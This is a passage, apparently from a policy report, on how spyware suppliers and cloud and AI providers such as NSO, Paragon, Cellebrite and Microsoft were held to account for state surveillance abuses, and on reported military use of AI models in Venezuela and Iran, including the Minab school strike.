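Amnesty tested 67 phones whose numbers were on the list and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The other tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone. The list does not show how many phones were infected, and the test results cannot be used to estimate that number because the 67 owners were not a random sample. But on some phones, Pegasus activity began within seconds of the time recorded on the list, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

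NSO denied that the list showed targets. Sunray testified that a customer had created the list by searching for phone numbers, and that it had nothing to do with whether Pegasus had infected a phone. In OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, the company says that it does not operate the systems it sells and has no access to data about its customers' targets. The second defence weakens the first, because if NSO can't see whom its customers target, it has little basis for saying who was not a target.

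The case of Cecilio Pineda, a Mexican journalist, shows how much the list does not establish. His number was on it, and gunmen killed him in March 2017. NSO's lawyers correctly replied that even if a customer had targeted his phone that February, this would not prove that Pegasus data was connected to his death. Researchers could not test the phone because it had disappeared.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

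WhatsApp had better evidence than most victims because the attackers had used its servers. In October 2019 it sued NSO in California over an attempt to infect about 1,400 devices that spring. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). That is at least 7% of the total, far too many to dismiss as an occasional mistake, though it does not show that most targets were innocent.

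#### NSO's own role

NSO had long said that its customers, not its staff, operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's court filings, which quote sworn testimony, describe NSO as much more involved. A former employee of an NSO affiliate said that the customer enters a phone number and presses "Install", and "the rest is done automatically by the system". An NSO executive testified that the company had obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attacks and had set up the servers that delivered the stolen data. NSO replied that it stood by its earlier statements. Both accounts may be partly true, since the customer chose the target and NSO built and maintained nearly everything else.

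The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) describes how NSO took WhatsApp's software apart and built a modified version that sent messages through WhatsApp's servers. These messages gathered technical details about the target's phone and then installed Pegasus. After WhatsApp fixed the weakness, NSO redesigned its software to avoid detection. Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for computer hacking and breach of contract. NSO argued that its customers had obtained the information, but she answered that the hacking law also covers anyone who conspires with the hacker.

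NSO also claimed the immunity from lawsuits that its government customers enjoy, but an earlier appeal ruling refused to extend it to a private company, according to RCFP, a press freedom organisation. A supplier can therefore be sued in an American court even when its government customer is immune. This precedent would be less useful against an AI developer whose model only analysed data that an agency already had, because nobody would have broken into a computer.

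The court still learned little about how customers used Pegasus. NSO made some of its source code available, but only to Israeli citizens in Israel, which Judge Hamilton called "simply impracticable" for a case in California. She penalised NSO by assuming a disputed fact in WhatsApp's favour. The Record reported that at a hearing in April 2025 she criticised NSO for wanting to use its fight against crime as a defence without disclosing how it had vetted its customers.

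*NSO lawyer names Mexico, Saudi Arabia, and Uzbekistan as spyware customers* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that the company's lawyer identified these governments at a hearing. NSO had previously treated such names as secret. According to The Record, NSO's filings also appeared to suggest that customers could legitimately target opposition politicians. If NSO holds that view, a pledge to target only criminals and terrorists protects politicians and reporters much less than it seems to.

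#### Damages and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471 in October because she read appeal court precedents as limiting them to nine times the award for losses unless the conduct was "particularly egregious". She wrote in her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to decide whether NSO's conduct met that standard.

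The final judgment was $4,447,190, less than the price of a single one-year licence to the WhatsApp attacks, for which NSO had charged as much as $6.8 million. The money alone would do little to discourage a company from repeating such attacks.

The injunction was a greater threat to the business. It bars NSO from collecting data through WhatsApp, reverse-engineering its code or creating new accounts, and requires NSO to delete the code it already has. NSO said such an order could "force NSO out of business". But the injunction covers only WhatsApp, and Hamilton excluded NSO's government customers from it because they were not parties to the case. She refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal, according to *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

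NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. It was still filing arguments in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of still targeting WhatsApp users (Bell, 2026) and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. She refused in October. Smalley (2026) reports that WhatsApp relied on one Meta engineer, who said he had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because the explanation could have helped NSO avoid detection. Hamilton called withholding these details "a calculated risk" and found the evidence insufficient.

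Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to impunity for the spyware industry. That may overstate the risk, since a court could in principle have a cleared expert examine the methods in private. But the same difficulty would arise if an AI developer had to prove that an agency had evaded its classifiers.

#### Journalists who could not sue

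People whose phones Pegasus infected have done much worse in American courts than WhatsApp. Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO in 2022. Their lawyers say someone used Pegasus against them at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, and more often just before they published major investigations. They wanted the court to make NSO delete the stolen information and name the customer. A judge dismissed the case on 30 September 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown that it belonged in California, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026).

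An American court has dismissed the journalists' case against NSO Group for the second time, and they plan to appeal again (Knight Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*). For now, the journalists cannot find out through an American court who was reading their messages, although an American company can recover the cost of repairing its servers.

### Inquiries in Europe

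The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in March 2022. NSO sent its head of compliance to answer questions that June. The company later told the committee that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two. In its 2023 report, the committee found serious abuses in Poland and Hungary and raised concerns about Greece and Spain. It could not force governments to hand over evidence, and several gave it little, citing national security. Parliament backed the committee's recommendations, including stricter conditions on future use of spyware, but could not make them binding by itself.

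In Hungary, a politician from the governing party admitted in November 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. The national data protection authority investigated and found nothing illegal in the cases it examined. But Hungarian law lets the justice minister approve surveillance for national security without a judge, and the European Court of Human Rights had found those rules inadequate in 2016. A finding of "lawful use" is reassuring only if the law has adequate safeguards, and an AI contract that permits "all lawful uses" has the same limitation.

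Poland has produced the most useful official count of people targeted with spyware. In December 2021 Citizen Lab reported that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition senator, 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. After the government changed two years later, the new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, reported in April 2024 that three Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number rose from six in 2017 to 162 in 2021, then fell to nine in 2022.

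Some of the 578 were probably legitimate suspects, so the figure is not a count of abuses. Even skilled outside forensic researchers had publicly identified only a handful of Polish targets. The services needed court approval for covert surveillance, but Polish judges have said that the applications did not name the tool to be used. A judge who approves what looks like an ordinary wiretap may not realise that it lets the police copy everything on the phone.

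#### The Greek Predator case

The Greek scandal involved Predator, a rival product from the company Intellexa. It began in 2022, when the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the leader of a centre-left party said someone had used Predator against them. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

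Koukakis faced both ordinary monitoring by the intelligence service and a separate Predator infection, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026). In August 2020 he asked the communications privacy regulator whether anyone was tapping his phone, and the intelligence service ended its wiretap the same day. In March 2021, before the regulator had answered him, parliament weakened oversight by changing the law so that the regulator could no longer tell people about national security wiretaps afterwards.

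Greek investigators identified 87 people who had received messages with links to Predator spyware. The intelligence service had officially monitored more than two dozen of them. That overlap is suspicious, but a prosecutor at the Supreme Court concluded in 2024 that no state agency had been involved with Predator and shelved that part of the case. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian. None was a state official, and the court suspended their sentences pending appeal.

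The question of who chose the targets has since reopened. The victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, asked prosecutors to revive the shelved case because of a document Dilian filed in an Israeli court. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that Dilian admitted in the document to selling Predator to Greek authorities. That admission is hard to reconcile with the finding that the state had nothing to do with the product, though it would not prove who used it against Koukakis. In November Kesses was still complaining of gaps in the prosecutors' inquiry, according to *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (Dnews, 2026). Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people allegedly linked to it for €1 million each, and Koukakis has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights.

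### What the export rules achieved

Export controls were the main tool that governments outside the buying country had for preventing these abuses. The table sets out the main Western rules.

| Rule | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement additions, December 2013 | Software and equipment for creating or running "intrusion software", and systems that monitor internet traffic | In force, but not legally binding; each of the 42 member states decides its own licences |
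| EU Regulation 2021/821, September 2021 | Listed surveillance products, and unlisted ones if the authorities warn the exporter, or it knows, of intended repression or serious rights abuses | In force; national authorities decide on licences |
| US Entity List, November 2021 | Exports of American technology to NSO | NSO was still on the list in October 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14093, March 2023 | US agencies' operational use of commercial spyware that poses certain security or human rights risks | Apparently still in force |

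The Wassenaar additions listed what governments should license but did not specify which buyers they should refuse. Israel follows the lists even though it is not a member, so Pegasus went through a licensing system much like the one intended under Wassenaar. The United States did not issue its own version of the rules on hacking tools until 2021, partly because security researchers had warned that an earlier draft would obstruct ordinary work on software flaws.

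The EU regulation mentions repression directly, but it did not stop Greece from licensing Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, which had a poor human rights record. Greece granted the licence on 15 November 2021, about two months after the regulation took effect, a Greek official told The New York Times in 2022. The regulation left the decision to Greek officials, and nobody in Brussels could veto it.

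The US blacklisting had a clearer effect. The Commerce Department acted because NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used to "maliciously target" journalists, activists and officials, among others. NSO has needed permission to obtain American technology ever since, and the listing damaged its reputation and finances. But NSO kept operating. In August 2024 its chief executive testified that it still had ways to install Pegasus. Its head of research answered "this is our business" when WhatsApp's lawyers asked whether NSO still put effort into defeating WhatsApp's security.

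Blacklisting may work better on a company that wants to keep respectable customers. The Record reports that the US government removed Sandvine, a network surveillance company, from the list after the company worked with officials to address their concerns. But a government can also change its mind without explaining why. In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. Two months later, the Athens court convicted one of them.

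The 2023 executive order instead restricts the US government as a buyer. An agency has to consider whether other governments have used a product to target activists or journalists, even if the agency plans to use it properly. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to care how all their customers use their products. NSO argued in November 2025 that WhatsApp's injunction would prevent the US government from using its products, so it evidently still hopes for American business (Starks, 2025, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*). The order's weaknesses are that agencies assess the risk themselves and that a president can revoke it.

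### After the licence

A licensing official assesses the country buying a tool, but abuse depends on which agency uses it and against whom. Poland was an EU democracy with courts and a free press when it bought Pegasus, so it would probably have scored well in NSO's rating system. Someone then hacked the manager of an opposition campaign, which no country score could have predicted.

Licences also serve the exporting country's interests. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences as a diplomatic tool and had renewed Saudi Arabia's access after the crown prince called the Israeli prime minister. A government that gains an ally from a sale has little reason to look for misuse afterwards.

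Israel tightened its export terms in December 2021, requiring buyers to sign a declaration that expressing an opinion or criticising the state did not in itself count as terrorism or serious crime. This limits the scope of use much better than an undefined promise to fight crime, but Israel announced no routine inspection of customers' logs to enforce it.

Withdrawing a licence or using the kill switch can prevent further infections, but neither recovers data the customer has already copied, so the El Faro journalists asked a court to order its deletion. A cut-off also ends every legitimate investigation that uses the tool, so both the supplier and the licensing state have a reason to hesitate.

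### Whether these rules reach AI models

The spyware rules may not cover general-purpose AI models. The EU regulation covers items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people, including by analysing their data. A developer could argue that it designed its model to answer questions and write software, even if the model can also be used to profile a journalist. That argument would be weaker for a version the developer had tuned for an intelligence service. The US executive order defines spyware as software that gets into a computer without permission, so it would not cover a model that analyses records an agency has bought.

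Governments can still control AI exports. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied states lost access without notice.

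The directive showed that a government can stop the supply of a hosted model within days. But it was apparently meant to limit cyber security risks, not to protect people from spying by foreign governments. The history of Pegasus supports Woodward and Rogoyski's complaint that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how customers deploy them.

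An export licence could carry stronger conditions for AI than it did for spyware. If the developer hosts the model, the exporting government could require the developer to keep usage logs and let an independent inspector read samples of them throughout the contract. The buyer would probably object to foreigners reading its secrets, and might choose a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Domestic sales need no export licence, so these conditions would not apply when an American developer supplies the Pentagon or an Israeli company supplies the Israeli police, and export law does not require anyone to ask what the customer will do with the product.

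## Suppliers that investigated or cut off a state customer

Since the start of 2025, three suppliers have acted against government customers without an order from an export authority. Microsoft disabled services used by an Israeli intelligence unit, the spyware maker Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, and Cellebrite, which sells tools for unlocking phones, stopped some Serbian customers from using its products. Each company had outside evidence that a customer had violated the agreed uses, but they had very different means of checking it.

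### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, comparable to the NSA. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters worked with two Israeli outlets and drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside the company and Israeli military intelligence. The unit usually kept calls for about a month, so an officer could play back the earlier conversations of someone who had only just attracted attention. Previously, the unit could record only people it had already chosen as targets.

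According to the leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units.

#### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once, after press reports in January 2025 about the military's use of its technology in Gaza. It ran an internal review and hired an outside firm, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its products had harmed people or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It also admitted that it could not see what customers do on their own servers, or what the ministry does in clouds run by other suppliers.

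The calls were on Microsoft's own servers, so those blind spots don't explain the mistake. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft engineers knew the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, apparently knew what the unit hoped to do with it. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one source told The Guardian. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored.

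Microsoft's head office may not have been told everything that staff at its Israeli subsidiary knew. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at the company worried that some of these employees had not been fully open. The later inquiry examined how some of the employees felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Microsoft has since promised to look at how it manages security clearances that foreign governments give its staff.

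OpenAI counts the involvement of its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard in its work with the Pentagon. A cleared engineer may be the only employee who sees a misuse, but secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from telling a manager who has no clearance.

#### What the second review could inspect

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. Smith said the company's records supported "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

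Billing records are a crude usage log. They can show that a customer stores a huge amount of data in a particular country, but not that the data consists of phone calls, or whose calls they are. Microsoft presumably had most of these records during the first review too. By August it also had an allegation precise enough to check against them. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company's privacy commitments barred it from seeing.

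Microsoft has good reason not to read customers' files, since hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud and would not want Microsoft to open their files whenever somebody complained. But without reading the files, Microsoft could not itself confirm the central allegation. A contract could avoid this problem by including a full audit right, which would let an independent inspector read a sample of the files in such cases.

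In a statement that The Guardian added to its article, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. The denial was not very credible, because Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud and AI services, including translation.

#### The cut-off

Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry. He did not name the unit. The company kept its other Israeli business, including cybersecurity work.

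Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article appeared. The unit had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The military could also have moved the work to another of its Microsoft accounts. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions and that Microsoft would not say how it would prevent such a move.

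Microsoft could act because its standard terms ban the mass surveillance of civilians, so it only had to decide whether the storage looked like mass surveillance. The Israeli military says that it follows international law and that its work with technology companies rests on "legally supervised agreements". Under an "all lawful uses" contract, Microsoft would have had to dispute the military's view of the law before it could disable anything.

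A scope limit like this does little if nobody checks whether the customer follows it. A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes, but Unit 8200 sources told The Guardian that officers had used the stored calls to identify such targets.

#### What Microsoft changed afterwards

The consequences inside Microsoft came months later, in May 2026, when it announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, was leaving. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the growth he achieved and mentions his "new professional path". Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* gives a different explanation. It reports that investigators from head office had visited Israel weeks earlier to examine the subsidiary's defence work, including use by units other than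 8200, and that several managers responsible for governance had also left.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to be strict. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* cites the risk of lawsuits and fines in Europe, where the servers were. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *data protection complaint filed against microsoft in ireland*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator. The group accuses Microsoft of facilitating war crimes and obscuring evidence of illegal data processing. These accusations go far beyond anything the company has confirmed, but the regulator has the power to demand answers, which newspapers and campaign groups lack.

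On 7 May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The next month Microsoft released the five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which says that Covington's findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was consistent with the terms, but the summary does not report what the ministry answered. It also doesn't specify which of the newspaper's allegations the evidence supported, or state outright that the unit broke the terms.

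The company promised five improvements:

- stricter review of national security deals before it signs them
- closer management of foreign security clearances
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and political circumstances change
- better guidance for employees
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

The reporting channel may be the most useful, since employees apparently knew about the call archive years before head office investigated it. None of the five would let anyone outside Microsoft inspect how a government uses the company's services.

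### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, a company founded in Israel, sells spyware called Graphite that can read messages on a phone without any action by the owner. It presented itself as a more careful supplier than the maker of Pegasus and said its contracts banned the targeting of journalists and civil society. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea, a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

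Paragon, like Microsoft, therefore learned of the suspected misuse from outside the company. Within a week, the press reported that Paragon had cut Italy off. Ministers at first said the contracts were still in force, but the government then said the two sides had agreed to suspend them while the authorities investigated.

#### The inspection of the logs

Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee, known as Copasir, investigated the case. By law its chair comes from the opposition, which gives it some independence from the government whose agencies it examines. Its members questioned Paragon and visited the two intelligence services that used Graphite, AISE (foreign) and AISI (domestic).

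According to the committee, an operator has to log in with a name and password, and each use of the spyware is recorded in a log on the customer's server. The customer cannot delete entries from the log, which Paragon cannot read. The committee could therefore search for particular phone numbers without relying on what the operators remembered.

The committee concluded in its June 2025 report that the domestic service had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia with proper authorisation, in an investigation into suspected aiding of irregular migration. It found no sign that either service had used Graphite on Cancellato.

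The surveillance of the two activists may have been legal under Italian law and still have violated Paragon's ban on targeting civil society. Even if the government said it was investigating a suspected crime, Paragon could object that its customer had hacked two people who run a rescue charity. The committee's job was to judge legality, not to enforce a supplier's contract.

#### The dispute over a further check

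Days after the report came out, Paragon told the newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against the journalist. It said it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities chose not to use this check. Italian officials replied that the check would have exposed secret operations to a foreign company, and maintained that the contracts had ended by mutual agreement.

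An intelligence service is right to be reluctant to show its targets to a private foreign company, but Paragon also reasonably wanted some form of check, because it could not otherwise tell whether its customer had broken the contract. A technical expert with a security clearance, accepted by both sides, could have examined the system and told Paragon only whether Cancellato's number was in it. If the contract had named such an expert, neither side could have presented the check as an insult or an intrusion.

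#### Later evidence from the phones

The committee's finding looked less complete a week after its report, when Citizen Lab announced that it had found Graphite on the iPhones of two European journalists, one of them Ciro Pellegrino, a colleague of Cancellato at Fanpage. The attacks on both phones came from the same account, so the researchers concluded that one customer was responsible, but they could not name it. Earlier tests of Cancellato's phone, an Android, had been inconclusive.

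Prosecutors in Rome and Naples then had experts examine the phones. In March 2026 they reported traces consistent with Graphite on the devices of Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia, all from the same night in December 2024. These traces are much stronger evidence that someone hacked Cancellato than WhatsApp's warning alone.

The shared date makes an Italian operator more plausible, because the domestic service said it was targeting the other two men. The date does not prove that the service also targeted Cancellato. The committee had searched the agencies' logs for him and found nothing, so either another customer attacked his phone or the logs were less complete than the committee believed. The Italian parliament would not have access to a foreign customer's log. To rule out incomplete logs, an expert would have to test whether the system records every use.

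### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite's main product lets police unlock a phone in their possession and copy its contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbia's police and security agency had used it on journalists and activists. In several cases the authorities had also installed their own spyware, which Amnesty called NoviSpy.

Serbian police stopped the journalist Slaviša Milanov in February 2024, apparently for a routine traffic check, and told him to leave his phone at the station's reception. When he got it back, he noticed that someone had changed the settings. Amnesty's Security Lab found traces of Cellebrite's tool on the phone, and then of NoviSpy, which someone had installed while the police had it. The authorities denied acting unlawfully.

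Cellebrite said it would investigate, and on 25 February 2025 it announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, without naming them. It published no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it inspected any records in Serbia or relied on Amnesty's evidence.

Three days later Amnesty published another case, in which police had used Cellebrite's product to unlock a student protester's phone. They did so on 25 December, nine days after the first report, so bad publicity had evidently not been enough to stop the practice.

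Some of the remedies did not depend on Cellebrite. Amnesty shared its evidence with Google, which removed NoviSpy from infected phones, and software makers fixed flaws that the unlocking tool had exploited. A suspension covers only the customers named in a report, whereas these fixes protect people from every customer of the tool, including those nobody has caught misusing it. But they also make the tool less useful to police with a legitimate warrant.

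Cellebrite did not respond with a similar suspension when Citizen Lab reported in early 2026 that authorities in Jordan and Kenya had used its tools on activists' phones. Because these suspensions are voluntary, a supplier can act in one case and not in another without having to explain why.

### The harm a cut-off can do

The strongest objection to these decisions is that a private company can interrupt a state's security work, including work that is legal and protects people, while the customer moves the abusive work elsewhere. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, argues that after Microsoft's decision "a corporate compliance team" can shut off Israel's "eyes and ears". Several intelligence sources told The Guardian that the call archive had helped prevent deadly attacks.

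There is now some evidence that cutting off a state customer can harm legitimate work. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, faces prosecution in the United States over his alleged part in the 7 October attacks. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports on court filings about six recordings of phone calls that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, gave to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative wrote that the Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt the authentication of the copies.

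The prosecution could still succeed. The FBI still has its copies, and by mid-October 2026 there was no report of a ruling on the request. But Microsoft had said its decision affected one unit of the defence ministry, and the effects apparently extended to the Shin Bet, which is a separate agency.

Military officials said at the time that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before losing access, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*. If that is broadly true, the cut-off did less damage to Israeli security than its critics fear, but it also did less to protect Palestinians. The recordings in the American case suggest that the backup had gaps, which may have affected ordinary evidence as much as abusive surveillance.

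A supplier could reduce this harm by freezing the data instead of just blocking access. It could preserve the files, stop new uploads and analysis, and let a court or an agreed inspector retrieve anything needed to prosecute a case or respond to an urgent threat. Freezing would also stop the customer from moving the evidence if the supplier did it before announcing an investigation, though in Microsoft's case the newspaper had already alerted the unit.

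How easily a customer can switch depends on the product. Large cloud companies offer much the same storage, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Claude within months. A police force whose supplier stops selling it a phone-unlocking tool may take longer to find another that works on the latest phones, and it may keep using the old one. Cellebrite stopped selling to Russia in 2021, but Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using its products.

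By May 2026 Israeli defence units had shifted a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates reported by Globes. Those two companies hold the government's main cloud contract, which is believed to let the state use their services more freely and to make it hard for the companies to cancel. Microsoft had enforced its terms and lost business to suppliers that had reportedly given up much of their power to do the same. This effect on competition may matter more than any one supplier's action. The defence ministry still wants some Microsoft products, and both sides reportedly hope to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

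The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on cut-offs, but a weaker reason never to use them. Without a cut-off, Microsoft would have had to keep hosting a system that it believed violated its own terms. If a law set the same limits for every supplier, the customer could not switch to a more permissive one among the companies the law covered.

### Who raised the alarm

| Case | How the supplier learned | What the supplier could inspect | What did most to check the customer |
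|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Israel | Journalists, with leaked documents and inside sources | Its own bills, emails and documents | The scope limit in Microsoft's terms, which gave it grounds to disable services |
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp's warning to users | Nothing in the customer's log without permission | Legislative review, using logs that the agencies could not delete |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty's tests of phones | Not public | Outside forensic tests, followed by a suspension and software repairs |

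Outsiders first reported the misuse in every case, although some of them relied on insiders who were willing to talk. No supplier discovered it through a routine check, and no government auditor reported it first. In Italy, the usage logs became useful only after WhatsApp's warning gave the committee a name to search for.

AI analysis would leave less evidence for outsiders to find. Milanov could hand his phone to Amnesty, and Cancellato could hand his to the prosecutors' experts. But if an agency bought a journalist's travel records and used a model on its own servers to build a profile, the journalist's phone would hold no evidence of it. The only evidence would be in the agency's usage log or in the memory of somebody who worked there.

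## What reports of actual use could establish

No government appears to have published a log of commercial AI use in a military operation, so reporters have relied mainly on anonymous officials and leaked company records, along with a few public statements by commanders and executives. These sources can show that a military used a model, but they rarely reveal what anyone asked it to do.

### The operation in Venezuela

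US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. The military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company that supplies much of the Pentagon's software. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

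The later litigation made the claim more credible, because Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. But the public still does not know what Claude did. According to a Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Claude's abilities range from processing PDFs to piloting drones. The article also reports that the raid killed 83 people, according to Venezuela's defence ministry, and that Anthropic's terms prohibit violent uses. These facts do not establish a breach, because the Pentagon had its own terms and Claude may have only summarised documents.

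Accounts of Anthropic's reaction also differ. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) reports that an employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, says the company raised concerns, which is stronger than asking a question. Anthropic would not discuss specific operations with Fox News, but said, "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance." Since the company could not read the military's prompts, asking Palantir may have been almost its only way to check.

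### Maven and the war on Iran

Officials said more about the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, then suggests targets and helps match weapons to them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in roughly the first month. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, credited "advanced AI tools" with helping commanders decide faster.

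Cooper was describing a whole campaign, but officials have occasionally been more specific. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

Claude's part in Maven is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that the model "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets, but this may be true only of the system as a whole. All three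 accounts describe how Maven normally works, not how the military used it for a particular strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. American databases still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, although walls had separated the school from the base since about 2017.

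Some early accounts blamed AI. The summary of OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public register of incidents, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. The explanation below the summary instead discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and states that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The entry is not good evidence of what caused the strike.

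Officials quoted by the Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had compiled the target list over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the site in the day or two before the strike, but they apparently missed the new walls and the separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even a simple internet search could have found the school. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that also killed civilians.

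A third account came out in September, when Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what they said. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. They entered the Minab site into the system with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

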